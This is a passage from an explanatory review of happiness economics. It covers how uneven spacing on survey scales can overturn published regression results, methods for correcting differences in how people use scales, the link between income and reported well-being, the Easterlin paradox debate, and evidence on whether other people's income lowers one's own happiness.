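| Rating one's own weight (two surveys) | 976 and 1,147 | 0.24 and 0.17 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 508 | 0.12 |

About 36% of people in the slider survey said they had meant the steps to be equal, about another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Age, sex, income and other characteristics explained almost none of this variation. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat an average C of 0.20 as a rough upper bound. The right figure for a whole population may well be lower, because one person may have large gaps where another has small ones, and these differences partly cancel out in an average. A relabelling, by contrast, assumes everyone's scale is uneven in the same way.

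They also tested Bond and Lang's point about differences within a category by asking people to rate their life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale. The two versions gave nearly identical regression coefficients, so these differences may matter little on long scales.

### How much of the published research is at risk

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran 1,610 regressions, containing 28,522 coefficients, from 73 papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For each coefficient, they looked for the relabelling closest to even that would overturn it. They count a relabelling as plausible if its C is no higher than the average they found among survey respondents, roughly 0.15 to 0.20. In the table, "main coefficients" are those that a paper's conclusions rest on.

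| What a relabelling could do | Plausible relabelling | Any relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of a coefficient (all coefficients) | about 25% | about 60% |
| Make a significant main coefficient insignificant | 15% | 24% |
| Make an insignificant main coefficient significant | 30% | 60% |

The 25% figure is less serious than it sounds, because about 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed, and many of these were probably close to zero. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the signs of main coefficients that were significant at the 5% level. Each reversal also uses its own relabelling, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the signs are wrong, or that any one scale would reverse them all.

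Relabelling can change a coefficient's significance more easily than its sign. About 85% of main coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance under a plausible relabelling, but 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabelling. Estimates from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were harder to reverse than others.

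Economists who distrust happiness data for this reason should also distrust data on other attitudes and preferences. In the five leading journals, some relabelling could reverse about 41% of the happiness coefficients, compared with 56% for risk aversion, 58% for trust and 44% for political preferences.

### Why ratios are less secure than signs

A price for unemployment, like the one calculated earlier, depends on the ratio of two regression coefficients. Relabelling the happiness scores can change that ratio even if it can't change the sign of either coefficient.

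In an invented example, a happiness scale has three answers. Unemployment reduces the share of people above the lowest answer by 10 percentage points and the share giving the highest answer by 2 points. A given rise in income increases both shares by 4 points. If the two steps between answers are equal in size, unemployment does (10 + 2) ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.5 times as much harm as the rise in income does good. If the lower step is twice as large as the upper one, the ratio is (20 + 2) ÷ (8 + 4), or about 1.8. If the upper step is twice as large, the ratio is about 1.2. Unemployment is bad and income is good in all three cases, but other step sizes can give any ratio between 0.5 and 2.5.

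Nine of the papers that Kaiser and Lepinteur reran included both unemployment and household income. On average, the ratio of the unemployment coefficient to the log-income coefficient could range from about −2 to −5 under plausible relabellings, and from −1 to −10 under any relabelling.

These differences grow when economists convert the ratio into money, because income enters the regression as a logarithm. In Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, the ratio is −1.65 if the steps are equal. Someone on the median income of $54,000 would then need about $226,000 more a year to make up for unemployment. With a C of up to 0.20, the ratio ranges only from −1.49 to −1.91, but the compensation ranges from about $186,000 to $312,000.

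Bond and Lang had found the same weakness in an estimate of how much unemployment harms a country's happiness compared with inflation. If happiness is normally distributed, one percentage point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. Stretching the top of the scale modestly lowers that figure to 1.00, and stretching the bottom by a similar amount raises it to 2.06. People who lose their jobs are probably among the least happy, so unemployment matters more when the steps at the bottom are larger. Anyone who uses such ratios to value public policies should therefore report a range.

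### Whether people use the scale alike

All these calculations assume that everyone has the same reporting function. Two equally happy people will give different answers if one uses an 8 for ordinary contentment and the other saves it for the best weeks of her life, even if both space the numbers evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur's sliders can't detect this difference, because 0 and 10 were fixed for everyone.

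Like other errors, these differences in standards mostly cancel out in large groups unless one group is stricter on average. Bond and Lang point out that when a survey offers three possible answers, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

If a survey question has four possible answers, a limited test of whether groups share a common reporting function is possible. Bond and Lang assume that latent happiness is normal, or can be made normal by a relabelling, and use the two lower boundaries between answers to fix the scale. They then check whether the highest boundary is in the same place for every group. They reject this in every case they test, including comparisons between age groups and between years in the same country. This is evidence against a common reporting function, but the test could also fail because the normality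 assumption is wrong. In very large samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

#### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can correct for such differences by having everyone rate the same fictional people. Suppose a Dane rates her own life 8 and an Italian rates his 7. Both then read a short description, or vignette, of a man with a steady job, a bad back and few close friends. The Dane rates this man's life 7 and the Italian rates it 6. If both picture the same man, the Dane is the more generous rater, and the two may be equally satisfied with their own lives. Viola Angelini and colleagues applied this method in 2014 to people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. They found that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the gap in life satisfaction between countries.

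The correction relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge themselves and the fictional person by the same standard. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone takes the description to portray the same level of well-being. Both are doubtful for life satisfaction. People may be harder on strangers than on themselves, and someone who values friendship above everything else will think the man in the vignette is worse off than someone who cares mostly about work would.

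Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011, using older English people's ratings of their physical and mental functioning. They first tested whether groups disagreed about how far apart two vignettes were, and not just about how high to rate them, since that would mean they weren't all imagining the same two people. To test response consistency, they compared the standards people applied to the vignettes with those implied by objective measures of their own functioning. They rejected both assumptions, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Response consistency is harder to check for life satisfaction, which has no such objective measures, so vignettes may replace one unknown bias with another.

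#### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues proposed a broader method in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They ask people to rate things for which the right answer should be the same for everyone, and use the answers to these calibration questions to estimate how each person uses scales in general.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate three shades of grey for darkness from 0 to 100, and that the average ratings are 20, 50 and 80. One woman rates the same shades 30, 50 and 70. Her ratings stay closer to the middle of the scale, so each point she moves away from 50 equals 1.5 points on the average person's scale. If she then rates her life satisfaction at 70, her corrected score is 50 + 1.5 × 20, or 80.

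Benjamin and colleagues found large differences in how more than 3,000 online workers used response scales. These differences were related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses. This is compatible with Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that the unevenness of people's steps between points on the scale is mostly unrelated to such characteristics, because a person can give high scores in general, or avoid the ends of the scale, and still space the steps evenly.

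Unlike vignettes, questions about shades of grey avoid much of the disagreement over what makes a life good. But they help only if people rate their lives the way they rate other things. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite the study as evidence that scale use is a stable trait of a person and doesn't depend on the subject. The method still assumes that the steps on each person's scale are equal. Most surveys from past decades also didn't ask the extra questions it requires, so it can't show whether people have changed what they mean by the numbers over those years.

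#### Response times

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use response times to help show where people are within each answer category, which is the information Bond and Lang said was missing. Someone on the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should hesitate, while someone well inside either category should answer quickly. A fast "very happy" therefore suggests more latent happiness than a slow one.

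Liu and Netzer confirmed in an online experiment that people answer faster when their happiness is further from the border between two answer categories. In some cases, the response times contradicted the usual assumptions about how latent happiness is distributed, but the evidence overall was consistent with the direction of the conventional results. Computer-based surveys can easily record response times. But people also delay because they read slowly or have just looked at their phone, so researchers have to separate these delays from real indecision. Researchers also can't tell from response times whether two people draw the border in the same place.

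#### Medians

Comparing medians instead of means avoids the problem of unequal steps. The median is the answer of the middle person when everyone is ranked from least to most happy, and relabelling the scale doesn't change who that person is. If everyone has the same reporting function, a group with a higher median under one set of numbers has a higher median under all of them. Researchers can adjust for income, age and other circumstances with median regression, which estimates how those circumstances relate to the median answer.

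The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far everyone else is from the middle. Suppose slightly more than half of group B had answered 7 and the rest had answered 2. B's median would be 7, well above A's 5, and would still be 7 if everyone who answered 2 had answered 0. A government worried about misery would want to know about the people with low scores.

Medians are also uninformative on short scales. In the 2006 American survey, 12% of people said they were "not too happy", 56% "pretty happy" and 32% "very happy". The median answer was "pretty happy", as it would be for most large groups of Americans. Telling those groups apart therefore requires a further assumption about where people are within that category. And if one group is stricter than another about calling themselves happy, its median will be too low, as its mean would be.

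## Income and happiness across people, countries and decades

Relabelling the happiness scale rarely reverses the link between income and reported happiness, but the strength of the link depends on whom we compare. Richer people report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones. Economists disagree about whether decades of economic growth raise a country's reported happiness.

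### Richer and poorer people in one country

Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used 1.5 million answers to the ladder question, which Gallup collected in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. They compared people who lived in the same country and were alike in age, sex, education, health, marriage and employment. The coefficient on the logarithm of household income was 0.40, so

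difference in ladder score = 0.40 × ln(higher income ÷ lower income)

Someone with twice another person's income scores about 0.28 points higher on average, at any level of income. The coefficient was between 0.35 and 0.45 in poor, middle-income and rich countries, and it was highest for people in middle age.

If the formula also holds when one person's income rises, the benefit of an extra $1,000 a year depends heavily on that person's starting income.

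| Income before | Income after | Rise in income | Gain on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 100% | 0.28 |
| $10,000 | $11,000 | 10% | 0.04 |
| $50,000 | $51,000 | 2% | 0.008 |
| $100,000 | $101,000 | 1% | 0.004 |

A person earning $100,000 would need an extra $100,000 to gain as much happiness as a person earning $1,000 gains from an extra $1,000. A logarithmic curve never levels off, but at high incomes it looks almost flat on a graph with dollars along the bottom.

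The formula fits the raw Gallup data well for the poorest three-quarters of respondents, but most richer respondents score somewhat above it. It also assumes that each step of the ladder represents the same gain in happiness. If steps near the top represent larger gains, rich people gain more happiness from $1,000 than the table suggests.

Income explains little of why some people are happier than others. *Income*, a chapter in Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve's 2023 textbook on well-being, estimates that income accounts for about 2% of the variation in happiness within a country, and many poor people are happier than the average rich person. The chapter also estimates that if everyone in a typical rich country had the country's average income, average life satisfaction would rise by only about 0.12 points.

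### Whether the effect levels off

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that money stops improving people's daily feelings at about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day's feelings in Gallup's daily poll of Americans. Good feelings became more common as income rose, but households with incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 had practically the same scores as those with more than $120,000. The $75,000 figure was the midpoint of the income band below those two. The claim was only about daily feelings. As *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* points out, people with incomes above $75,000 still evaluated their lives more highly the more they earned.

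Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, reached the opposite conclusion about feelings. In his experience-sampling study, 33,391 employed Americans used their phones over several weeks to rate their feelings on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

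Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-analysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator (*Income and emotional well-being*, 2023). They looked at happier and less happy people within each income band, as well as the average. They found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20%. At the 15th percentile (people less happy than 85% of those with similar incomes), the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, a value statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, and at the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. These patterns roughly cancelled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

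Kahneman and Deaton saw a plateau because of the questions Gallup asked. At high incomes, the average score for good feelings was 89% of the maximum. Yes-or-no questions that nearly everyone answers the same way can identify unhappy people, but they can't distinguish the contented from the delighted. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a dementia test on which most healthy people get full marks, so it can't measure differences in their intelligence. They suggest that the unhappiness found at incomes above $100,000 may come from things like bereavement, heartbreak and depression, which more money does not relieve. Deaton took no part in the re-analysis and may not agree with it.

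The disputed effect of income on happiness is small. In the phone data, median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

The straight line may also not hold for Americans in general, because the people in the phone study had chosen to take part. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey and a large German survey that found no relation between income and daily happiness. The evidence that richer people feel better from day to day is therefore weaker than the evidence that they rate their lives more highly.

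### Whether money is the cause

None of these comparisons shows that money makes people happier. According to *Income*, teenagers with higher well-being later earn more than their less happy siblings, so part of the link may exist because happiness raises income.

One solution is to follow the same people as their incomes change. The coefficients are then much smaller, at 0.04 in Britain, 0.08 in Germany and 0.06 in Australia, against 0.16, 0.26 and 0.16 when researchers compare different people in the same surveys. But the chapter advises against relying on the smaller figures. Mistakes in reported income distort year-to-year changes more than they distort lasting differences between people, and a pay rise may not affect satisfaction in the year it arrives.

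Lotteries offer better evidence because their winners are random. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) studied Swedish players for up to 22 years after the draw, and larger prizes had a similar effect on well-being throughout that time. To compare a prize with a salary, researchers have to treat it as yearly income, so a $200,000 prize might count as $10,000 a year for twenty years. On that basis, *Income* reports that a one-unit increase in log income (nearly a tripling of income) raised well-being by 0.38 points. Assuming that winners spend the money faster would lower this estimate, because the same gain in well-being would be divided by a larger rise in yearly income.

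The lottery figure is close to the 0.40 that Oparina and colleagues found, so much of the happiness gap between richer and poorer people probably comes from money. But a lottery winner becomes richer than other people as well as richer than before. Economic growth tends to raise everyone's income together, and people might feel no better off if everyone else gained too.

### Richer and poorer countries

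Differences between countries are larger. In the Gallup data, people in low-income countries average 4.5 on the ladder, and people in high-income countries average 6.7. The coefficient on the logarithm of national income per head is 0.75, so average scores are about half a point higher in a country with twice the income per head. National income accounts for about 60% of the variation in country averages, compared with 2% for individuals, mainly because averaging removes most of the personal differences unrelated to money.

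Part of this gap reflects other things that rich countries tend to have. Oparina and colleagues adjusted for the make-up of each population and then for five social variables: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Adding the five variables reduced the coefficient from 0.62 to 0.35. Among high-income countries it fell from 1.14 to 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while among low-income countries it fell only from 0.52 to 0.37 and remained significant.

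The interpretation of the lower figures depends on whether income affects life expectancy and corruption or is affected by them. If people in richer countries live longer because their countries can afford better hospitals, then holding life expectancy constant leaves out part of income's benefit. If honest officials help the economy grow and also improve life in other ways, then ignoring corruption attributes some of those improvements to income. Oparina and colleagues say they can't tell from the Gallup data which is the case. Their result for rich countries therefore doesn't rule out that growth improves lives by paying for health care and other public goods.

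Easterlin thought that history might explain why rich countries are happier. The countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first were also the first to introduce job protection and a social safety net. If those policies made people happier, rich countries could be happier without income being the direct cause.

### The Easterlin paradox

Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer people were happier than poorer ones, but that American happiness had shown no lasting upward trend between 1946 and 1970, while incomes grew. Happiness rose for some years and then fell back. According to *Income*, Americans are still no happier on average than they were in the 1950s.

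Data from one country can't show whether growth raises happiness, because growth might have made Americans happier while something else made them less happy. The modern version of the paradox therefore compares countries. In this version, richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but long-run growth in happiness is not significantly related to long-run growth in income. Happiness can still rise over time, as long as it rises no faster in countries whose economies grow faster. Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare their incomes with other people's, which also rise. People may also get used to higher incomes or change how they use the happiness scale.

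In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers made the best-known case against the Easterlin paradox. Using data on far more countries than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that the relation between income and happiness across countries was similar to the relation among people within a country, and that happiness tended to rise as a country's economy grew. If people cared only about how their income compared with their compatriots', rich countries should be no happier than poor ones. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparisons play a more limited role. Differences between countries don't strictly establish this, because people might also compare their country with the rest of the world.

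In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) reply that Stevenson and Wolfers mistook the effects of booms and slumps for those of long-run growth. Both sides agree that happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards. If a survey series covers only the recovery, income and happiness will rise together even if people are no happier than they were before the recession. In a later paper with Daniel Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers left out the fifth wave of the World Values Survey, although it was available, so most of their countries had only about ten years of data. They also split longer European series into ten-year pieces.

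Easterlin and O'Connor's own test has two steps. They first fit a straight line to each country's happiness scores, which gives an average change per year. Then they check whether that change is larger in countries with faster growth:

change in happiness per year = a + b × yearly growth in income per head, in per cent

In 54 countries from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, with an average of 28 years of data, an extra percentage point of annual economic growth was associated with an extra rise in average happiness of 0.001 points a year. In 96 countries from the Gallup World Poll, with an average of 14 years of data, the figure was 0.002. Neither estimate was statistically different from zero. If the estimates are right, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take 1,000 years to raise average happiness by one point in the first case and 500 years in the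 second. Easterlin and O'Connor also give a figure of 100 years, based on the largest coefficient in any of their regressions, 0.01.

#### How small is too small?

Growth would raise happiness slowly on this measure even if the paradox were false, so a gain of one point in a hundred years does not by itself show that growth is almost useless. An extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 to log income each year. If national happiness followed income as individual happiness does, with a coefficient of 0.40, it would rise by an extra 0.004 points a year and take 250 years to gain one point. The other estimates convert in the same way.

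| Comparison | Coefficient on log income | Years for one extra percentage point of growth to add one point |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same country | 0.40 | 250 |
| Swedish lottery players | 0.38 | about 260 |
| Countries, without controls | 0.75 | about 130 |
| Long-run trends, values surveys | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Long-run trends, Gallup | 0.2 | 500 |
| Largest estimate from Easterlin and O'Connor | 1.0 | 100 |

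The 100-year estimate therefore implies that growth does more for happiness than the comparison between people suggests. The main estimates, 500 and 1,000 years, imply that growth does less, but they have wide margins of error. Given the published standard errors, the coefficient on log income could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5 in the values surveys and from about −0.4 to 0.8 in the Gallup data. Both ranges include zero, the value the paradox implies, and 0.40, the figure for individuals.

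Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, asked whether the correlation is "too small to matter". Country trends are not yet enough to answer this, because an effect of the size found among individuals would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes in a country over fifteen or thirty years.

*Income* reports a similar problem in European data that go back to the early 1970s. When the researchers adjusted for unemployment and inflation, the coefficient was 0.29, close to the figure for individuals, but its standard error was 0.17. When they also adjusted for changes common to all the countries in a given year, the coefficient fell to 0.08.

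#### Which countries belong in the test

The result also depends on how researchers treat countries that left communism. Their economies collapsed around 1990 and then recovered, but in 13 of them, including Slovenia and Ukraine, the values surveys began too late to record most of the collapse. Life satisfaction in these 13 countries rose an average of 0.09 points a year while income grew about 5% a year. Including them raises b from 0.001 to 0.005, which is significant at the 10% level. Easterlin and O'Connor leave them out of the main test because the data for these countries cover only a recovery. They also find that among the 13, satisfaction did not rise faster where the economy grew faster.

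This is a reasonable argument, but applying it to the Gallup data removes all 27 countries that the paper classes as transition countries. One of them is China, where income grew by about 6% a year between 2006 and 2019 and the average ladder score rose by 0.05 points a year. With the transition countries included, b rises from 0.002 to 0.006 and is significant at the 5% level.

Easterlin and O'Connor also show that if they require only ten years of data per country instead of twelve, b in the Gallup data rises to 0.005 and becomes significant at the 10% level, even without the transition countries. They see this as a sign that shorter series pick up booms and slumps. But the change adds only eight countries, including Yemen and the Central African Republic, where income and happiness both fell. A few countries in serious trouble may therefore have produced the link between income and happiness.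 That would fit De Neve and colleagues' finding that happiness responds more to economic decline than to growth.

### Two papers from 2026

Two papers published in 2026 differ on whether economic growth makes people in poor countries happier. Oparina and colleagues find that it does. *The Easterlin Paradox: Misconceptions about Economic Growth and Happiness* (O'Connor 2026) finds no meaningful long-run link even in poorer countries, relying mainly on trends O'Connor had calculated with Easterlin.

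| | Oparina and colleagues | O'Connor |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2009–2019 | 2005–2019 in Gallup data, 1981–2019 in the values surveys |
| What the method compares | Each country's yearly scores and income with its own average | Each country's long-run trend with other countries' trends |
| Controls | Population characteristics and unemployment, with and without the five social variables | None |
| Poorer countries in the Gallup data | 24 low-income countries | 71 "less-developed" countries |
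| Coefficient on log income for those countries | 0.8 to 1.1, significant | About 0.2, not significant |

They largely agree on rich countries. Oparina and colleagues find no significant link between income and happiness over time with any set of controls, but their estimates are very imprecise, and they say the true effect could be substantial in either direction. With all the controls, the coefficient is 0.27, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to 1.1.

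#### Time span

Oparina and colleagues use at least ten yearly observations per country, so their coefficients partly reflect whether people are happier in good economic years than in bad ones. They adjust for unemployment to reduce this problem, but a poor harvest or a fall in export prices can lower incomes without raising unemployment much. O'Connor argues that this kind of analysis can't isolate long-run trends, and the size of the coefficients supports that criticism. For lower-middle-income countries the coefficient is 2.3 with all the controls, which would mean that doubling a country's income adds 1.6 points to its average score. Comparisons between people and between countries both suggest a much smaller effect.

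*Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) links national income to everyday feelings as well as life satisfaction in 33 European countries. Its models separate changes within countries from differences between them, but a rise in a country's income can still be a temporary boom rather than lasting growth.

O'Connor's method, by contrast, reduces each country's history to one trend in happiness and one in income. This removes most short-term movements but leaves few data points and wide margins of error.

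#### Controls

The social variables make a large difference for rich countries and little for poor ones. In high-income countries, the coefficient over time is 1.2 when controlling only for country and year, 0.7 after adding population characteristics, and 0.3 after also adding the social variables. In low-income countries it stays close to 1 throughout. Oparina and colleagues find a significant link in poor countries with or without the controls, so the controls can't explain why the two papers disagree about those countries.

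#### Choice of countries

The two groups of poorer countries are very different. O'Connor's 71 less-developed countries include Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, all of which Oparina and colleagues class as high-income. The link could be weak on average across such a mixed group but stronger among the poorest countries.

Oparina and colleagues keep the former communist countries. Of the 13 whose data cover only the recovery, eight are in the lower-middle-income group on their country list, which may help explain that group's very large coefficient. The low-income group contains fewer of these countries, so its result is less open to this objection.

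O'Connor also points to individual countries. In Nigeria, the poorest country with enough data in the values surveys, income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. With a coefficient of 0.40 on income, satisfaction would have risen by more than 0.6 points. Satisfaction in India stagnated despite similarly fast growth, and in Brazil it rose only modestly while income more than doubled.

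These cases show that growth does not guarantee greater happiness in a poor country, but the evidence on each is limited. India's trend is based on three surveys, because Easterlin and O'Connor had to discard two others that used only part of the answer scale. In the Gallup data, Nigeria's average ladder score rose slightly between 2006 and 2019, while India's fell by about 0.1 points a year. Something other than income must have been lowering Indians' scores, and it could have hidden a benefit from growth.

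The survey question may matter too. Oparina and colleagues use only the ladder question, which makes people think more about wealth and power than other questions do. O'Connor suggests that this could strengthen the ladder's long-run link with national income.

The effect of growth may also depend on who gets the extra income. O'Connor cites work by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, who found that growth was more likely to come with rising happiness where income inequality was stable or falling and social capital, such as trust between people, was not declining. If so, no single coefficient describes the effect of growth on happiness, even among equally poor countries.

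## Whether other people's income lowers one's own happiness

A pay rise could make one person happier and still leave the country no happier on average, if it makes other people slightly less happy. Economists express this idea by adding other people's income to the usual regression:

happiness = a + b × ln(own income) − c × ln(reference income)

A person's reference income is the typical income of her reference group, the people whose incomes she compares with her own. The coefficient b measures how much her happiness rises with her own income, and c measures how much it falls as her reference income rises.

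Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.5 and c is 0.4. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so a doubling of income has these effects:

| Whose income doubles | Change in her happiness |
|---|---|
| Hers only | 0.5 × 0.69 = +0.35 |
| The reference group's only | −0.4 × 0.69 = −0.28 |
| Everyone's | (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.69 = +0.07 |

In an economy that grows by 2% a year, incomes take about 35 years to double. Average happiness would rise by only 0.07 points in that time, which surveys could easily miss. Yet in any one year, someone with twice the income of a similar compatriot would be 0.35 points happier. The model could therefore produce the Easterlin paradox, and Andrew Clark, Paul Frijters and Michael Shields used a model of this kind to explain the paradox in a 2008 review. If c were as large as b, growth would not raise average happiness.

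The ratio of c to b is the share of a pay rise's benefit that comes from gaining on other people. It is 80% in this example, so she would get only 20% of the benefit if everyone got the same rise.

National data give a rough idea of the ratio between the comparison effect, c, and the effect of one's own income, b. If everyone in a country compares themselves with the same group, differences between them measure b, while long-run national trends measure b − c. The coefficient on log income was about 0.40 among people in the same country, and 0.1 or 0.2 in Easterlin and O'Connor's trends. At face value, c would be 0.3 or 0.2, three-quarters or half of b. But the margins of error on those trends are wide enough that c could be anything from zero to more than b.

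The model fits differences between countries badly. If people compare themselves only with compatriots, the coefficient between countries should also be b − c. It is actually 0.75, which is larger than b, perhaps because rich countries have other advantages.

People's purchases don't reveal c either. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) points out that most people can't change what others consume, so someone who resents her neighbours' wealth may buy exactly the same things as someone who never notices it. Economists therefore use survey answers to study this question.

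### Why the comparison effect is hard to measure

Researchers rarely know whose income a person compares her own with, so they usually pick a reference group for her, such as people in her area or people of her age and education, and calculate its average income. If she compares herself with her sister instead, that average is a poor measure of her reference income, and the estimate of c will tend to be too small.

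In *Who Compares to Whom?*, Clark and Senik (2009) analysed answers to direct questions in the European Social Survey, collected in 2006 and 2007 from about 19,000 people in paid work in 18 countries.

| Whose income would you be most likely to compare your own with? | Share |
|---|---|
| Work colleagues | 36% |
| Friends | 15% |
| Family members | 6% |
| Others | 7% |
| Don't compare | 36% |

A quarter of the respondents said comparing incomes was not at all important to them, while 28% rated its importance in the top three points of a seven-point scale. A single c for a whole population therefore averages over people who care a lot and people who say they don't care at all. Some of those who say they don't care may compare incomes without noticing, or may not like to admit it.

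People who attached more importance to comparisons were less happy on average, although unhappiness could also lead people to compare. Those who compared themselves with colleagues were happier than those who chose another group, and those who compared themselves with friends were the least happy. Clark and Senik suggest that colleagues' pay is less painful because people can use it to judge their own future pay.

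Other people's success can make someone hopeful before it makes them envious. Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild described this in 1973 and called it the tunnel effect. In their example, a driver is stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, he cheers up because he expects his own lane to move next. If it never does, he ends up angrier than before.

A regression estimates only the net effect of envy and hope. If envy adds 0.4 to c and hope subtracts 0.3, the estimate will be 0.1, even though people mind a great deal about being left behind. Claudia Senik found that people in Russia, the new market economies of eastern Europe and the United States were more satisfied when others in their occupation earned more, while people in western Europe were less satisfied. Danish workers were also more satisfied when others in the same firm earned more. People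 may still feel envy where others' higher earnings go with greater satisfaction, but something else outweighs it.

Comparisons with neighbours have further problems, because rich areas differ from poor ones in other ways. They often have better schools and safer streets, which would hide a comparison effect. They also have higher rents and prices, whose effect would look like a comparison effect. If the same salary buys less in a rich area, people on that salary will be less happy there even if they never think about the neighbours.

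People also choose where to live. Luttmer gives the example of someone who inherits money after a death in the family. She is grieving, and she can now afford to move to a richer area, so the data will show an unhappy person among rich neighbours. Alternatively, people in rich areas may set a higher standard for calling themselves happy, which would lower their answers without lowering their latent happiness.

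### Evidence from similar workers and neighbours

In an early and influential test, published in 1996, Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald studied about 5,000 British workers. They estimated a reference income for each worker, based on what people with the same characteristics typically earned. Among workers with the same pay, those with higher reference incomes were less satisfied. But a reference income calculated from education and occupation may also reflect their other effects, such as higher expectations of what a job should offer.

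Luttmer used neighbours as the comparison group instead. His data came from an American survey that interviewed about 10,000 people in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. He matched respondents to areas with about 150,000 inhabitants on average, so "neighbours" here means the people of a small city or a large district. The main sample consisted of people who were married or living with a partner at both interviews, and they rated their happiness from 1 to 7.

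He predicted each area's earnings from its mix of industries and occupations and from what those jobs paid in the rest of the country. He used these predictions instead of actual earnings because local events, such as a change in the quality of local government, can affect both earnings and mood.

In the main regression, the coefficient was −0.21 on neighbours' earnings and 0.12 on own household income. The second figure understates the effect of own income, so the comparison doesn't show that neighbours' earnings matter more. People report their income inaccurately, and the regression also included the value of their home, which captures part of income's effect. When Luttmer left out housing and used the couple's occupations to correct for misreporting, the coefficient on own income rose to 0.37 and the one on neighbours' earnings was −0.28. The ratio of c to b is then about 76%, close to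 the ratio in the invented example. With these estimates, doubling everyone's income would raise happiness by about 0.06 points.

Luttmer tested the other explanations one by one.

- **Selection.** Following the same people between the two interviews removes any lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people. The coefficient was −0.23, about the same as before, but it was significant only at the 10% level. When he also restricted the sample to people who had stayed in the same area, the margin of error was too large for the result to mean anything.
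- **Prices.** In expensive areas, wages tend to be higher too, so a nurse there may be no worse off than a nurse elsewhere. Luttmer therefore replaced people's own income with the national average for their occupation. The coefficient on neighbours' earnings shrank from −0.21 to −0.12 but remained significant, so prices may account for part of the original estimate.
- **Higher standards for "happy".** People with richer neighbours also worried more often about paying their bills and argued more with their partners about money. They didn't argue significantly more about sex or in-laws. How often people worry about bills is harder to redefine than happiness. But Luttmer found no clear effect on an index of depression symptoms.

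The results also suggest that people compare themselves with their neighbours. Among people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month, the coefficient was −0.31, against −0.12 among those who did so less often. Socialising with relatives, colleagues or friends from elsewhere made no significant difference. Nearly all of the effect on happiness disappeared when Luttmer held constant people's satisfaction with their home, finances and leisure time.

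#### Small areas and large ones

Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2017), in *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives*, found that the effect of other people's income on one's own happiness depends on how large the neighbourhood is. They used the ladder answers of more than 437,000 Americans whom Gallup interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and compared the median income of each person's postcode (about 7,500 residents on average) with that of the whole metropolitan area.

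People were happier in richer postcodes (a coefficient of 0.06) and less happy in richer metropolitan areas (−0.17). The coefficient on own income was 0.34, so doubling income across the metropolitan area would cancel about half the benefit of doubling one's own. Ifcher and colleagues then added measures of the possible explanations for these patterns.

| What the regression also holds constant | Postcode income | Metropolitan income |
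|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Neighbours' ladder scores and satisfaction with the city, as a sign of good public services | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Local rents, as a sign of the cost of living | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Where people expect to be on the ladder in five years | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| All of these | 0.01 | −0.05 |

People are happier in rich postcodes, seemingly because services there are good, and less happy in rich metropolitan areas, seemingly because rents there are high. When all the controls are included, neither the postcode's average income nor the metropolitan area's has a coefficient significantly different from zero. Ifcher and colleagues conclude that either comparing incomes has no effect on happiness, or pleasure in other people's good fortune offsets the effect.

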